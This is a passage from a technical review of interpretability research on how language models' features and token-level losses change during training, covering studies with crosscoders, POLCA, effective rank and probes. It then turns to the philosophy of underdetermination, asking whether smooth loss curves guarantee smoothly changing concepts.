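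The training loss predicted the order equally well, using the best possible threshold, which Howe chose after the fact. But its median warning was only 50 steps, so it registered the change almost as it happened, while the internal measure gave earlier warning. Someone trying to keep a model's values in step with its abilities would therefore have less warning if they relied on the loss curve.

Howe also trained 15 networks that could not develop induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None set off a false alarm. Howe then designed a language in which attention to the previous token is useful on its own. In this language, the warning sign appeared in all ten networks that could never learn to copy. Requiring an early trace of the behaviour as well as the internal sign eliminated these false alarms.

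The 975-step gap between the warning and the ability changed with the training procedure. Halving the learning rate or the number of examples per step more than doubled it. A ratio predicted the timing better than a fixed gap. Over 80 runs, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the warning step, so after a warning at step 5,000 one would expect it at about step 5,950. Howe noticed this pattern only after collecting the runs, so he fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the warning step and then tested it on five new runs at a learning rate he had not used before. The ability appeared within that range in all five.

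Howe acknowledges several limits. The study forecasts one ability in small networks, and it depends on already knowing what comes before that ability. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody knows what comes first. A company training a frontier model has only one run and no comparison runs in which the ability cannot form, so it cannot estimate how often its warnings would be false. In related tests on grokking, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms failed when the training procedure changed. All of these results concern the acquisition of new abilities. No one has identified what precedes a change in an existing concept, so a forecaster of this kind would have no known signal to monitor.

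### The four combinations

The table has only one example, a weak one, of sudden internal change beneath smooth behaviour, the combination that would most undermine the argument from smooth curves. The lack of examples is weak evidence that such changes are rare, because researchers usually choose tasks on which something visible happens and use the visible jump to decide when and where to look. They would find a sudden reorganisation beneath a flat loss only by measuring internals throughout a run in which nothing seemed to be happening. Nearly every entry in the table also shows a model acquiring something new rather than replacing a mechanism it already had. Grokking is the main exception, and the replacement there was mostly gradual.

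| | Internals gradual | Internals sharp |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour sharp** | Grokking in modular addition (Nanda and colleagues): the general method grows slowly, and the memorised answers disappear faster. Parity in most networks (Barak and colleagues): weights on the relevant bits grow throughout the plateau. | Induction heads in language models (Olsson and colleagues) and in a matching game (Singh and colleagues). Syntactic attention in BERT (Chen and colleagues): the internal change comes first. Stages in small transformers (Hoogland and colleagues), though change within a stage may be slow. |
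| **Behaviour smooth** | Parity in wide polynomial networks (Barak and colleagues), judging by the steady fall in error. One part of the induction mechanism learned while the others are clamped (Singh and colleagues). | BERT with syntactic attention penalised (Chen and colleagues): sudden gains on particular lengths of text beneath a smooth total, with only indirect evidence about internals. |

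## Language-model loss taken apart, token by token

Researchers cannot yet follow every mechanism in a large language model as it trains, but they can measure its loss token by token. At every checkpoint, they record the loss on each token in a fixed set of texts that the model never trains on, then check whether the individual curves are as smooth as their average. This tests models trained on ordinary text for sudden improvements hidden by the average, and researchers don't need to know the models' features to do it.

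### Tokens that get worse before they get better

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tracked perplexity on individual tokens for OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They used checkpoints from six model sizes, between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, and about 102,000 tokens from a collection of books. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity from a given point in training onward, then sorted the tokens into those that had levelled off, those still improving and those getting worse. Total perplexity declined gradually, yet each group contained a significant number of tokens. Only about 60% of tokens fit any group, and the curves for the rest fluctuated too much to classify.

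The tokens whose perplexity levelled off early were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation marks. Other tokens' perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first tenth of training. In larger models, the perplexity of these tokens typically rose and then fell again. Xia and colleagues looked for a feature these tokens shared, such as part of speech or position in the text, but found none.

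The researchers also generated text by favouring, at each step, words to which the 125-million-parameter model gave more probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The results were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". In larger models, the probability of such passages rose early in training, then fell and ended up low. The total loss on human text fell during both periods, so it did not reveal the reversal.

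One result supports the argument from smooth curves. OPT models of different sizes made similar predictions on the same groups of tokens when their total perplexity was the same. So within one family trained on the same data, total perplexity is a good guide to which tokens a model has learned to predict.

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen asked whether the irregularities in single tokens' curves were just noise. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with different starting weights and differently shuffled text, and tracked a million tokens across 222 checkpoints. Many curves had sudden rises and falls that recurred from run to run. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in a second run than to 99.93% of the other curves in that second run. Because the text order differed between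 runs, no particular batch of text can have caused the recurring changes. Chang and colleagues conclude that the changes depend on the state the model has reached, so that some things can be learned only after others.

The rises can be large. Of the million tokens, 269 were in both the 5% with the most forgetting during training and the 5% predicted best at the end. For 92% of these, the loss at some point rose suddenly by more than 1.7 nats, which cuts the probability of the right token to less than a fifth of its previous value, and later recovered. These are extreme cases, so they are weak evidence of how common such reversals are, but they show that a single prediction can get much worse and then recover while the total loss declines smoothly.

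### A sigmoid for every token

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, built an explanation of the total loss out of such curves. They carried out more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. To the loss on each token i they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that passes from one plateau to another:

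ℓᵢ(a) ≈ cᵢ + Δᵢ [1 − σ(λᵢ(a − τᵢ))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Here a is the position on the horizontal axis, which can be training steps, amount of data or model size. cᵢ is the final plateau, and Δᵢ is the size of the drop. The learning time τᵢ is the midpoint of the drop, and λᵢ is its steepness. The middle 80% of the drop spans about 4.4/λᵢ on this axis, so a larger λᵢ means a narrower transition.

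The rate at which this curve falls is a pulse, a bump centred on τᵢ with height Δᵢλᵢ/4 and area Δᵢ. The total loss falls at the average of all the tokens' pulses. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time and shifted the pulses to a common centre. The groups' pulses then had nearly the same shape. That allowed them to replace every token's own pulse with a single shared one, g, and write

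−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ,

where p(τ) is the spectrum of learning times, the share of tokens learned at each point. If the shared pulse is narrow, the loss at any moment falls in proportion to the number of tokens being learned just then. A spectrum that thins out as τ^−(1+α) gives an excess loss that falls as a^−α. This is much the same explanation of the power law as in the quantization model, except that the learning times come from measurements on real text instead of an assumption.

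The measured spectrum roughly followed a power law, and the rate of loss decline calculated from it closely matched the actual rate. The same held when Wang's team plotted token losses against the amount of data, using 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model, and against model size, using 60 models trained on 10 billion tokens each. For model size, a token's "learning time" is the size at which separately trained networks begin to predict it well. The models also learned tokens in a plausible order, with frequent tokens before rare ones, tokens predictable from nearby words before those that required long contexts, and books and web pages before code.

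A test on artificial data supports the claim that the spectrum determines the shape of the total loss curve. The researchers trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, all equally common. It mastered the short expressions first and the long ones last, and its total loss fell almost in a straight line rather than as a power law. Changing the mix of easy and hard examples therefore changed the shape of the curve, as the theory predicts.

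If the theory is right, giving a model the text it is about to learn should also speed up training. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a reference model and estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens. They ranked passages by the share of tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the high-ranked passages and fewer of the low-ranked ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

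### How abrupt are the steps?

Fitting a sigmoid partly assumes what it finds, because it describes every curve as a single passage between two plateaus. If a token improves twice, or gets worse and recovers, the fit still shows one transition, and everything else counts as error. The fit does not force that transition to be abrupt, since a token that improved steadily over the whole run would get a small λ. Because single-token curves have both peaks and dips, Chang and colleagues fitted them with a flexible curve made of 25 straight segments instead of a sigmoid. Wang and colleagues defend the sigmoid as a simple way to find the main event in a noisy curve, not as a claim about the exact course of learning.

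Whether the word "stepwise" in the paper's title is accurate depends mostly on how long the drops take relative to the whole training run, which the paper does not report. It gives a median λ of 0.313 without its unit. By the formula, the middle 80% of a typical drop then takes 14 units. That would be 1.4% of a 1,000-unit run, which is short enough to call a step, but 28% of a 50-unit run, which is closer to a gradual decline. The printed curves do have clearly localised drops, but they are for tokens chosen for their strong signal. A million of the token curves are public, so other researchers can settle how abrupt the drops are.

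They also don't say what share of tokens in real text fit badly, never improve or get worse, although they allowed the fitted curves to rise as well as fall and included a category for unlearned tokens. In the arithmetic test, only 5,955 of 10,000 examples had a transition within the observed period in both of the runs they compared. The nearest available figure for ordinary text comes from Xia and colleagues, who could not place roughly 40% of tokens in any group, although they fitted straight lines rather than sigmoids.

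The close match between the calculated and measured totals does not make up for these gaps, because errors in individual fits can cancel when averaged over many tokens. Average pulses from seven kinds of text, from web pages to code, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average. This is weaker evidence for a shared pulse than it appears, because cosine similarity is a lenient measure here. Two sigmoid pulses score above 0.99 even when one is a fifth wider than the other.

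Better evidence for abruptness comes from comparing early and late tokens. In the earlier calculation with gradually learned parts, a part that is learned ten times later also takes ten times as long to learn. But Wang and colleagues found that late pulses were about as wide as early ones, so late drops are short compared with the wait before them. In the arithmetic task, they also increased the share of examples that the network was about to learn, and the network learned them earlier, but the peak of the pulse hardly changed. If the amount of practice alone set the speed of learning, the drops should have become steeper too. For real text, noise could also explain the similar widths, because a sigmoid fitted to a nearly flat but jumpy curve will fit some fluctuation, and fluctuations may well have the same width early and late in training.

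*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a separate study of another model family, OLMo-2, found that a power law described a substantial fraction of token curves well, although the curves varied greatly, were often noisy and had no obvious shared form. Wang's team rejects power laws for single tokens, but bases this on representative examples rather than a count. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, since either formula can fit a sufficiently noisy curve tolerably well. In both analyses, the smooth power law of the total loss comes from averaging very different curves.

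The practical success of reweighting does not show whether models learn each token in a sharp step or gradually. In a second version, Wang and colleagues forecast each passage's future loss with a power law and kept adjusting the mix during training. This sped up training by a factor of about 1.12, much the same as before. A passage contains many tokens, so its loss can follow a smooth curve even if the model learns individual tokens in steps. But the method relies only on models learning different texts at different times, which would be equally true if every token improved gradually. The evidence for this staggered learning is therefore strong, while the evidence that each token is learned in a sharp step is moderate.

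### Splitting the loss by direction in the weights

Even the loss on a single token can reflect more than one skill. To predict the hundreds digit of 457 + 268, a network has to add 4 and 2 and include the 1 carried from the tens. If it learns to add digits at one time and to carry at another, the token's loss curve mixes the two. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method called POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation) to separate them. It splits the loss by example and by direction in the space of the network's weights.

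1. At regular checkpoints, the researchers find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, keeping each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. They discard directions along which the average loss rises over the course of training.
2. For each example x and direction b, they calculate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along b. This is approximately (b · ∇L(x, θₜ)) × (b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)), where θₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint t. In words, it is the slope of the example's loss along b, multiplied by the distance the weights moved along b. They add a small correction for curvature, then sum the changes over time to get a curve for each example and direction.
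3. For each direction, a clustering algorithm groups the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The contributions from different directions can cancel out. If movement along one direction lowers the loss on a token by 0.3 nats while movement along another raises it by 0.3, the token's ordinary loss curve stays flat. POLCA can therefore reveal changes that splitting the loss by token alone would miss.

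Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a transformer with about 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they clustered the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves, the clusters reflected the digit's position but not carrying. The highest share of carries in any cluster was 0.514, hardly better than in a random group, since about half of all random sums carry into a given place. With POLCA, the highest share was 0.973. The team counted a cluster as having a hidden breakthrough if its curves accelerated most, on average, after step 1,000, when the total loss had already flattened. This was true of 35.5% of the POLCA clusters and none of the ordinary-loss clusters.

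Both comparisons somewhat favor the method. The purity score takes the best cluster found anywhere, and POLCA produces a new set of clusters for every direction, so it has many more chances to find a good one. In the team's own control, randomly chosen directions scored 0.902, so most of the gain in purity comes from splitting the loss along some set of directions, not from choosing the right ones. The choice matters much more for the hidden breakthroughs, which fell to 3.1% of clusters with random directions. This drop would be expected if real breakthroughs lie along particular directions and random directions mix them together. But every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, however gentle, so the 35.5% figure counts changes that come late and does not by itself show that they are abrupt.

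The researchers then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter language model trained on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 of 30 directions, and 22 of those 26 had at least one cluster that a simple grammatical pattern could describe. One cluster, for example, consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Some clusters changed suddenly along particular directions while the ordinary loss on the same tokens was smooth. When the researchers clustered by ordinary loss instead, they found breakthroughs only very early in training.

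Another direction separated phrases that rename a noun, as in "Paris, the capital of France", from phrases that look similar but do something else, such as items in a list. When weight changes along this direction lowered the loss on one kind of phrase, they tended to raise it on the other, though usually by less. Other weight changes kept the ordinary loss on both kinds smooth.

Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested their method only on small models and that it would take a lot of computing resources on large ones, because it needs curvature calculations and very frequent checkpoints. One direction may mix several concepts, and the best choice of directions is an open question. The automatic labels can identify grammatical patterns but miss many other skills. The curvature correction assumes something about individual examples that the researchers consider unlikely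 to be true, although the correction makes little difference in practice. The clusters for each direction also exclude, on average, 53% of the Wikipedia tokens, because movement along that direction raised those tokens' loss overall.

### Why a falling token loss does not show that a concept was replaced

These studies make it likely that language models acquire many abilities at different times, some fairly abruptly, while the total loss falls smoothly. That counts against the second step of the argument from smooth curves. But these are abilities like carrying a digit or predicting a preposition, and gaining them looks like learning something new rather than changing an existing concept.

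Suppose the loss on the last word of "The whale surfaced to breathe" suddenly drops. The model may have learned a fact about whales while still treating them as fish, or it may have begun to sort sea creatures by descent, as in the earlier example of restructuring. The token's loss curve could be identical in both cases. A simultaneous drop in the loss on other words about whales, such as those about milk and warm blood, would suggest restructuring but not prove it, since the model could have added a concept of mammals and kept its old concept of fish for other purposes. To find out which change occurred, researchers would need to track the model's features from one checkpoint to the next.

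We might expect replacement to leave a different trace, with the loss rising on some tokens as it falls on others. The reversals in the OPT models, the recurring episodes of forgetting and the mirrored clusters on Wikipedia all fit this pattern. But Chang and colleagues point out that a rising loss on one token need not mean the model has got worse. For example, suppose a model is trained on texts that report the toss of a fair coin. If it always gives heads a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.11 nats when the text says heads and 2.30 when it says tails, an average of 1.20. Once it learns that the two are equally likely, its loss on heads rises to 0.69, but its probabilities are more accurate and its average loss falls to 0.69.

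Some of the forgetting probably has a similarly modest cause. In the five runs that Chang and colleagues studied, the models' predictions first came to resemble simple word frequencies, then the statistics of two-token sequences, and then those of three, four and five tokens. A common word in an unusual place is easy to predict from its frequency alone and becomes harder to predict once the model takes the preceding word into account. The model does change how it predicts, and some of its predictions get worse as a result, but the earlier method used only word frequencies, and no one would have tried to teach the model values in those terms.

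## Internal features compared across training checkpoints

To follow a concept through training, researchers have to locate it inside the model at one checkpoint and look for it again at the next. This is difficult because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, and a concept's direction in the activations can change while the same inputs still activate the concept. Some recent studies avoid both problems by learning one dictionary of features for many checkpoints. Their results are evidence about whether the world model changes smoothly, which is the third step of the argument from smooth curves.

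### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe another network's activations with a large dictionary of directions. It approximates the activation x at each token as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is the strength of that feature at that token, and b is a constant. Its training penalises errors in the approximation and also penalises the use of many features at once, so only a few of the thousands of strengths are above zero at any token. The resulting features are often easy to interpret.

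Two autoencoders trained on two checkpoints produce two separate dictionaries. Researchers can match the entries afterwards, as *sparse features through time* did for checkpoints of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. A crosscoder makes the matching unnecessary. It reads the activations of all the chosen checkpoints on the same text and computes a single set of strengths, but it has a separate direction for each checkpoint c:

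x(c) ≈ b(c) + f₁d₁(c) + f₂d₂(c) + … + fₙdₙ(c).

The penalty for using feature i at checkpoint c grows with the length of the feature's direction at that checkpoint, dᵢ(c). If an early checkpoint does not distinguish plural nouns, a long direction for plural nouns would only increase the error and the penalty there, so training shrinks it almost to nothing. A feature with lengths of 0.02, 0.9 and 1.0 at three checkpoints was therefore missing at the first and present at the other two.

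### Grammar features in three models

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how three models of about a billion parameters each learn subject-verb agreement: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. The models had to continue openings such as "The octopi", where "have" is right and "has" is wrong. Pythia's accuracy was near 50%, or chance, after 128 million training tokens and above 90% after 4 billion. It then stayed level until the last checkpoint, at 286 billion. Activations in the middle layer kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, and in OLMo they changed from 33 billion tokens to 3 trillion.

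To measure how much a feature contributes to agreement, Bayazit and colleagues used the score

m = ln p(wrong word) − ln p(right word).

A feature's indirect effect is how much m rises when the feature's strength is set to zero. They estimated this from gradients, then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum of the sizes over all the checkpoints compared. A feature with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 thus has shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. When they actually removed features from Pythia, the results agreed better with these shares (rank correlation of 0.95) than with the lengths of the directions (0.79). So a feature's presence is an imperfect guide to how much the model uses it.

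At 1 billion tokens, Pythia relied on detectors for the word endings "-ans" and "-ists" and for the single word "woman". At 4 billion, the important features included detectors for regular plural nouns and for plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". At 286 billion, they included detectors for prepositions, multi-word names and nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". The researchers labelled the features without seeing which checkpoints relied on them.

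They listed the ten most important features at each checkpoint and grouped them by where their effects were concentrated, which gives these counts:

| Where the feature matters | Pythia (1, 4 and 286 billion tokens) | OLMo (4, 33 and 3,048 billion) | BLOOM (6, 55 and 341 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint only | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Second only | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Third only | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| First and second | 4 | 1 | 3 |
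| Second and third | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| First and third | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 23 | 20 |

Two thirds of these features matter at only one checkpoint. In a direct comparison of Pythia at 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, 6 features were specific to the earlier checkpoint, 8 were specific to the later one, and 3 were shared.

The counts probably overstate the turnover. A list of the most important features at each checkpoint favours those that peak there. When Bayazit and colleagues plotted Pythia's top 100 features, the most important ones were mainly shared between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. They also set every effect below 0.1 to zero before calculating shares, so a feature with an effect of 0.11 at one checkpoint and 0.09 at another counts as belonging wholly to the first. Small differences in share can also determine a feature's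 group. For example, an OLMo feature with shares of 36%, 34% and 30% counts as shared by the first two checkpoints only.

The shift from particular words to abstract grammar also has exceptions. In Pythia, the detector for nouns formed from verbs is specific to the last checkpoint, but in OLMo a similar detector is specific to the first. Three of the seven features specific to OLMo's last checkpoint respond to line breaks.

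Bayazit and colleagues describe single-language features in BLOOM merging into features that several languages share. For example, a detector for main verbs that mattered mostly at 6 billion tokens responded only to English. The languages shared more of their top ten agreement features at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. A shared feature replacing several separate ones would be restructuring, but the evidence from individual features is mixed. Another feature that mattered mostly at 6 billion tokens already detected plural nouns in six languages, and a multilingual detector for relative pronouns mattered about equally at all three checkpoints.

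### Features followed through 32 checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features at much closer intervals. They trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Twenty of the checkpoints come from the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps, to capture early changes in detail.

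Some features exist in the random starting weights and gradually fade during training. Most others begin to form around step 1,000, when the model has read about 2 billion tokens, or 0.7% of its training text. Some of these appear abruptly and others gradually. More complex features tend to come later, though the correlation is modest (0.31). Many features that respond to repeated text or to a particular context form between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so the model keeps acquiring features for much of training.

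Features usually last once they have formed. Most were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that forms at that step can be present at no more than 21 (66%) and has to last almost to the end of training to pass 60%. This is good evidence against frequent wholesale replacement of features.

Ge and colleagues also found a sharp turn around step 1,000. The direction of a typical feature before that point was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterwards. It then rotated slowly, and at the end of training it was still noticeably similar to what it had been just after the turn. The turn may largely reflect features forming rather than a reorganisation of everything the model knew, because most of these features hardly existed before step 1,000, and the direction of a feature with almost no strength means little. Up to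 about that point, the model mainly learns the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, as in the runs that Chang and colleagues studied, and its loss falls quickly towards the lowest value that such statistics allow.

A feature's role can change even when the feature persists. Ge and colleagues traced which features help the smaller model choose the verb in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Features that detect plural nouns came first. Later, the model developed features for the phrase that separates subject and verb and for the point where that phrase ends, and three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. This helps to reconcile the two crosscoder studies, since most features persist but a model can change which of them it relies on for a given task.

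A crosscoder can make one concept look like several. Ge and colleagues found three features that respond to long repeated passages. Each existed during a different stretch of training and appeared and disappeared abruptly, as if the model had twice replaced its concept of repetition. But larger dictionaries contained more of these features than smaller ones, while each checkpoint after step 2,000 used almost exactly one of them. The model was probably refining a single concept, and the larger dictionaries split its history among more features. Ge and colleagues say such cases are rare.

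This weakness matters especially for restructuring. A crosscoder computes one set of feature strengths for all checkpoints, so it cannot represent well a feature that responds to different inputs at different times. Suppose a model's concept of fish gradually stops including whales. The crosscoder can represent this as one feature for fish including whales that ends and another for fish without whales that begins. A gradual change in a concept's boundary could therefore look like a sudden replacement, and a small change might not show up at all.

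### The overall shape of representations

Other studies measure activations or weights as a whole instead of looking for particular features. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction, then

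effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares of the variance give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

While the loss of Pythia and OLMo models fell almost steadily, their effective rank dropped sharply, then doubled or tripled, and then declined. As effective rank grew, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. As it then declined, the Pythia models' accuracy on factual quiz questions rose suddenly. The effective rank of an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters may have grown and shrunk again late in its training on about 4 trillion tokens.

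Here effective rank clearly reverses direction while the loss falls, but it is hard to say what this means for the model's concepts. Effective rank depends only on how variance is distributed across directions. A model could replace one set of concepts with another without changing its effective rank, or change it by strengthening some of the features it already had. The directions with the most variance also may not matter most. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten directions from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on a science test barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.85. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 0.23, no better than guessing.

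Li and colleagues also reproduced the three phases in a small linear model. This required only that some tokens be much more common than others and that the model have fewer dimensions than there were tokens. The phases could therefore result from learning common tokens before rare ones, without any change in the model's set of internal concepts. Li and colleagues call their findings mainly correlational.

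Their measurements also cover the training after pretraining, when developers shape a model's conduct. In an 8-billion-parameter model, training on example answers and on human preferences raised the effective rank, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it. The overall geometry therefore still changes while developers are teaching the model values, though the same doubts apply about what the change means.

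A study of weights gives some support to the argument from smooth curves. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured singular values, the factors by which a weight matrix stretches its inputs along different directions, and expressed each as a share of their total. In models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters, these shares changed most while the loss was falling fastest and settled as the loss began its long, slow decline. In the smallest model, they settled around step 1,000, when the change per step fell from a peak of about 10⁻² towards 10⁻⁴.

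The weights kept changing long after the shares had settled. Singular values, like effective rank, don't depend on which directions a network uses, so all of those directions could rotate without changing the singular values. Zhang and colleagues also show that the learning rate divided by the size of the weights limits the change per step. Weights tend to grow during training, so the later stability may partly reflect smaller relative steps.

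### Number features that form smoothly

The best evidence for gradual formation comes from Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026). *Convergent Evolution* studied how language models represent the whole numbers from 0 to 999 in their embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens before any layer has processed them. Number embeddings typically contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, much as final digits do.

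Fu and colleagues trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. As training went on, they measured the strength of the repeating patterns. They also tested how well a linear classifier could use the embeddings to work out a number's remainder after division by T. They scored the classifier by

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. For T = 10, κ reached 0.85 in the finished model, which means that the classifier was right about 87% of the time where guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Both the patterns and the classifier's score improved smoothly, with no phase transition in these internals.

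In a network that learned only modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found that similar periodic features led to a sudden jump in performance on new sums. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, repeating about 500,000 sums roughly 1,000 times. With one common optimiser, the network grokked from one random seed but never generalised from another. Training repeatedly on a narrow task therefore seems more likely to produce a jump than training on ordinary text.

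A possible reason is that ordinary text provides several separate clues about numbers. When Fu and colleagues broke the link between numbers and the words around them, κ for T = 10 fell from 0.85 to 0.29. When they kept the link but cut the text into short windows, κ rose with window length, from 0.41 at 2 tokens to 0.47 at 4, 0.52 at 8 and 0.72 at 64. A concept that draws on many weak clues can improve a little with each one, whereas an induction head is of little use until all its parts work.

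The classifier's score is an average over a thousand numbers, so it could rise smoothly even if the model learned each number suddenly. The features are also newly acquired, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model later reorganised them.

### Fifty training runs compared

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues examined whether models change internally in the same way when training starts from different seeds. They trained 45 new Pythia models, bringing the total to ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At successive checkpoints they fitted probes, simple classifiers that read linguistic information such as parts of speech, names or sentiment from the activations. They then measured the angle between the probes' directions at neighbouring checkpoints, where 0° means the directions had not changed and 90° means they were unrelated.

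The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until step 10,000, and then declined to around 20° by the end of training. The pattern was similar across seeds, and the average correlation between model sizes was 0.94. A developer could therefore use small models to estimate when the largest shifts will happen in a bigger one, at least within this range of sizes.

Fifty models could all change suddenly at the same step, so consistency across them does not show that change is gradual. The decline in the angle after step 10,000, or 7% of the way through training, is better evidence that the later period is stable. But the angle roughly follows the learning rate, which peaks near step 2,000, so smaller updates may explain part of the decline. The remaining 20° could be noise from fitting new probes each time or a slow drift that adds up. Multiple-choice answers also settled slowly. At step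 10,000, a model's answers agreed only moderately with its final ones (κ of about 0.5), and agreement kept rising until the end of training.

Two of the ten runs at the largest size had spikes in the loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues sorted checkpoints into five states using statistics of the weights. Long before their benchmark scores fell, these two runs had entered one state too early and missed the normal transition to the next. This has limited use as a warning so far, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

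### Gaps between checkpoints and gaps in the dictionary

Widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden. The comparison of Pythia at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens skips more than 98% of training. If a feature's effect grew at a constant rate over that period, it would appear absent at one checkpoint and present at the next. The last eight checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used are still about 14,000 steps, or 29 billion tokens, apart. Neither study can show whether a late change took a few hundred steps or ten thousand.

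Dictionaries also miss part of a model's activations. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's approximation, the loss rose by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. Part of the difference arises because an early model performs worse to begin with, so a poor approximation can do less damage. But the approximation is still worst at the end of training, where late restructuring would have to be found. Barez and colleagues list further problems with sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features, features that split or absorb one another, and dictionaries that differ between random seeds.

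A clear pattern in the activations may also be useless to the model. In the number experiments, an LSTM, an older type of network, developed stronger repeating patterns than the transformer, yet the classifier could not read remainders from the LSTM's embeddings at all. The differences between numbers with the same remainder were much larger than the differences between remainders. Similarity scores can likewise miss a change in how later layers use a feature, because the feature's direction and the inputs it responds to can stay the same. Measuring the feature's effect on a task addresses this, but only for that task.

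### Which changes count as restructuring, and how late they come

The largest changes come around step 1,000, within the first 1% of Pythia's training, and are mostly new features forming. Training on a model's conduct comes later, so these early changes can't leave what it learns from that training tied to outdated features.

The features for grammatical agreement are the best candidates for later restructuring. In Pythia, one detector for regular plural nouns had 99% of its effect at 4 billion tokens and 1% at 286 billion, while a detector for plural nouns in technical writing had all of its effect at 286 billion. If this is not an artefact of the dictionary, the model changed how it recognised plural subjects during the last 98% of training, and the change did not show in its accuracy. In BLOOM, the increase in features shared between languages came after the first 16% of training. Both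 cases are more like grokking than the reclassification of whales, because the models reached much the same answers by different means.

None of these studies found a familiar category that came to cover different things late in training, and none tracked a concept such as harm or lying. The feature closest to the concept of a person was a detector for plural nouns that refer to groups of people, such as "students". It was one of the three features that Pythia relied on at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but it gives little evidence about which beings a model would treat as people.

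## Equal performance, different internal concepts

The checkpoint studies leave open the more basic question of whether a model's loss determines its concepts. Philosophers of science call a version of this problem underdetermination: the same observations can fit theories with different accounts of what the world contains. If two models can predict equally well with different concepts, a smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee that a model's concepts change smoothly.

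### Newton, Einstein and what survives a change of theory

Newton explained the motion of the planets by a force that acts between masses across empty space. In Einstein's general relativity there is no such force, and a planet follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime. The two theories nevertheless give almost the same orbits. Relativity adds a slow turning of the orbit's long axis, by

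Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

radians per revolution, where M is the mass of the Sun, G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's long axis and e is its eccentricity. For Mercury this comes to 0.10 arcseconds per revolution, or 43 per century, and an arcsecond is only 1/3,600 of a degree. For the Earth it is 3.8 per century. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported an unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit in 1859, and Einstein accounted for it in 1915. An average error over all the planets would hardly distinguish the theories, although they disagree about whether gravitational force exists. The French mathematician Élie Cartan even restated Newton's own theory in terms of curved spacetime, with the same predicted orbits.

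Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a scientific revolution replaces concepts even where the words stay the same. Newtonian mass is conserved, for example, while Einstein's can be converted into energy. Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) lists theories that predicted well but relied on things that don't exist, such as caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) and the ether supposed to carry light. On this evidence, predictive success is a poor sign that a theory's concepts will last.

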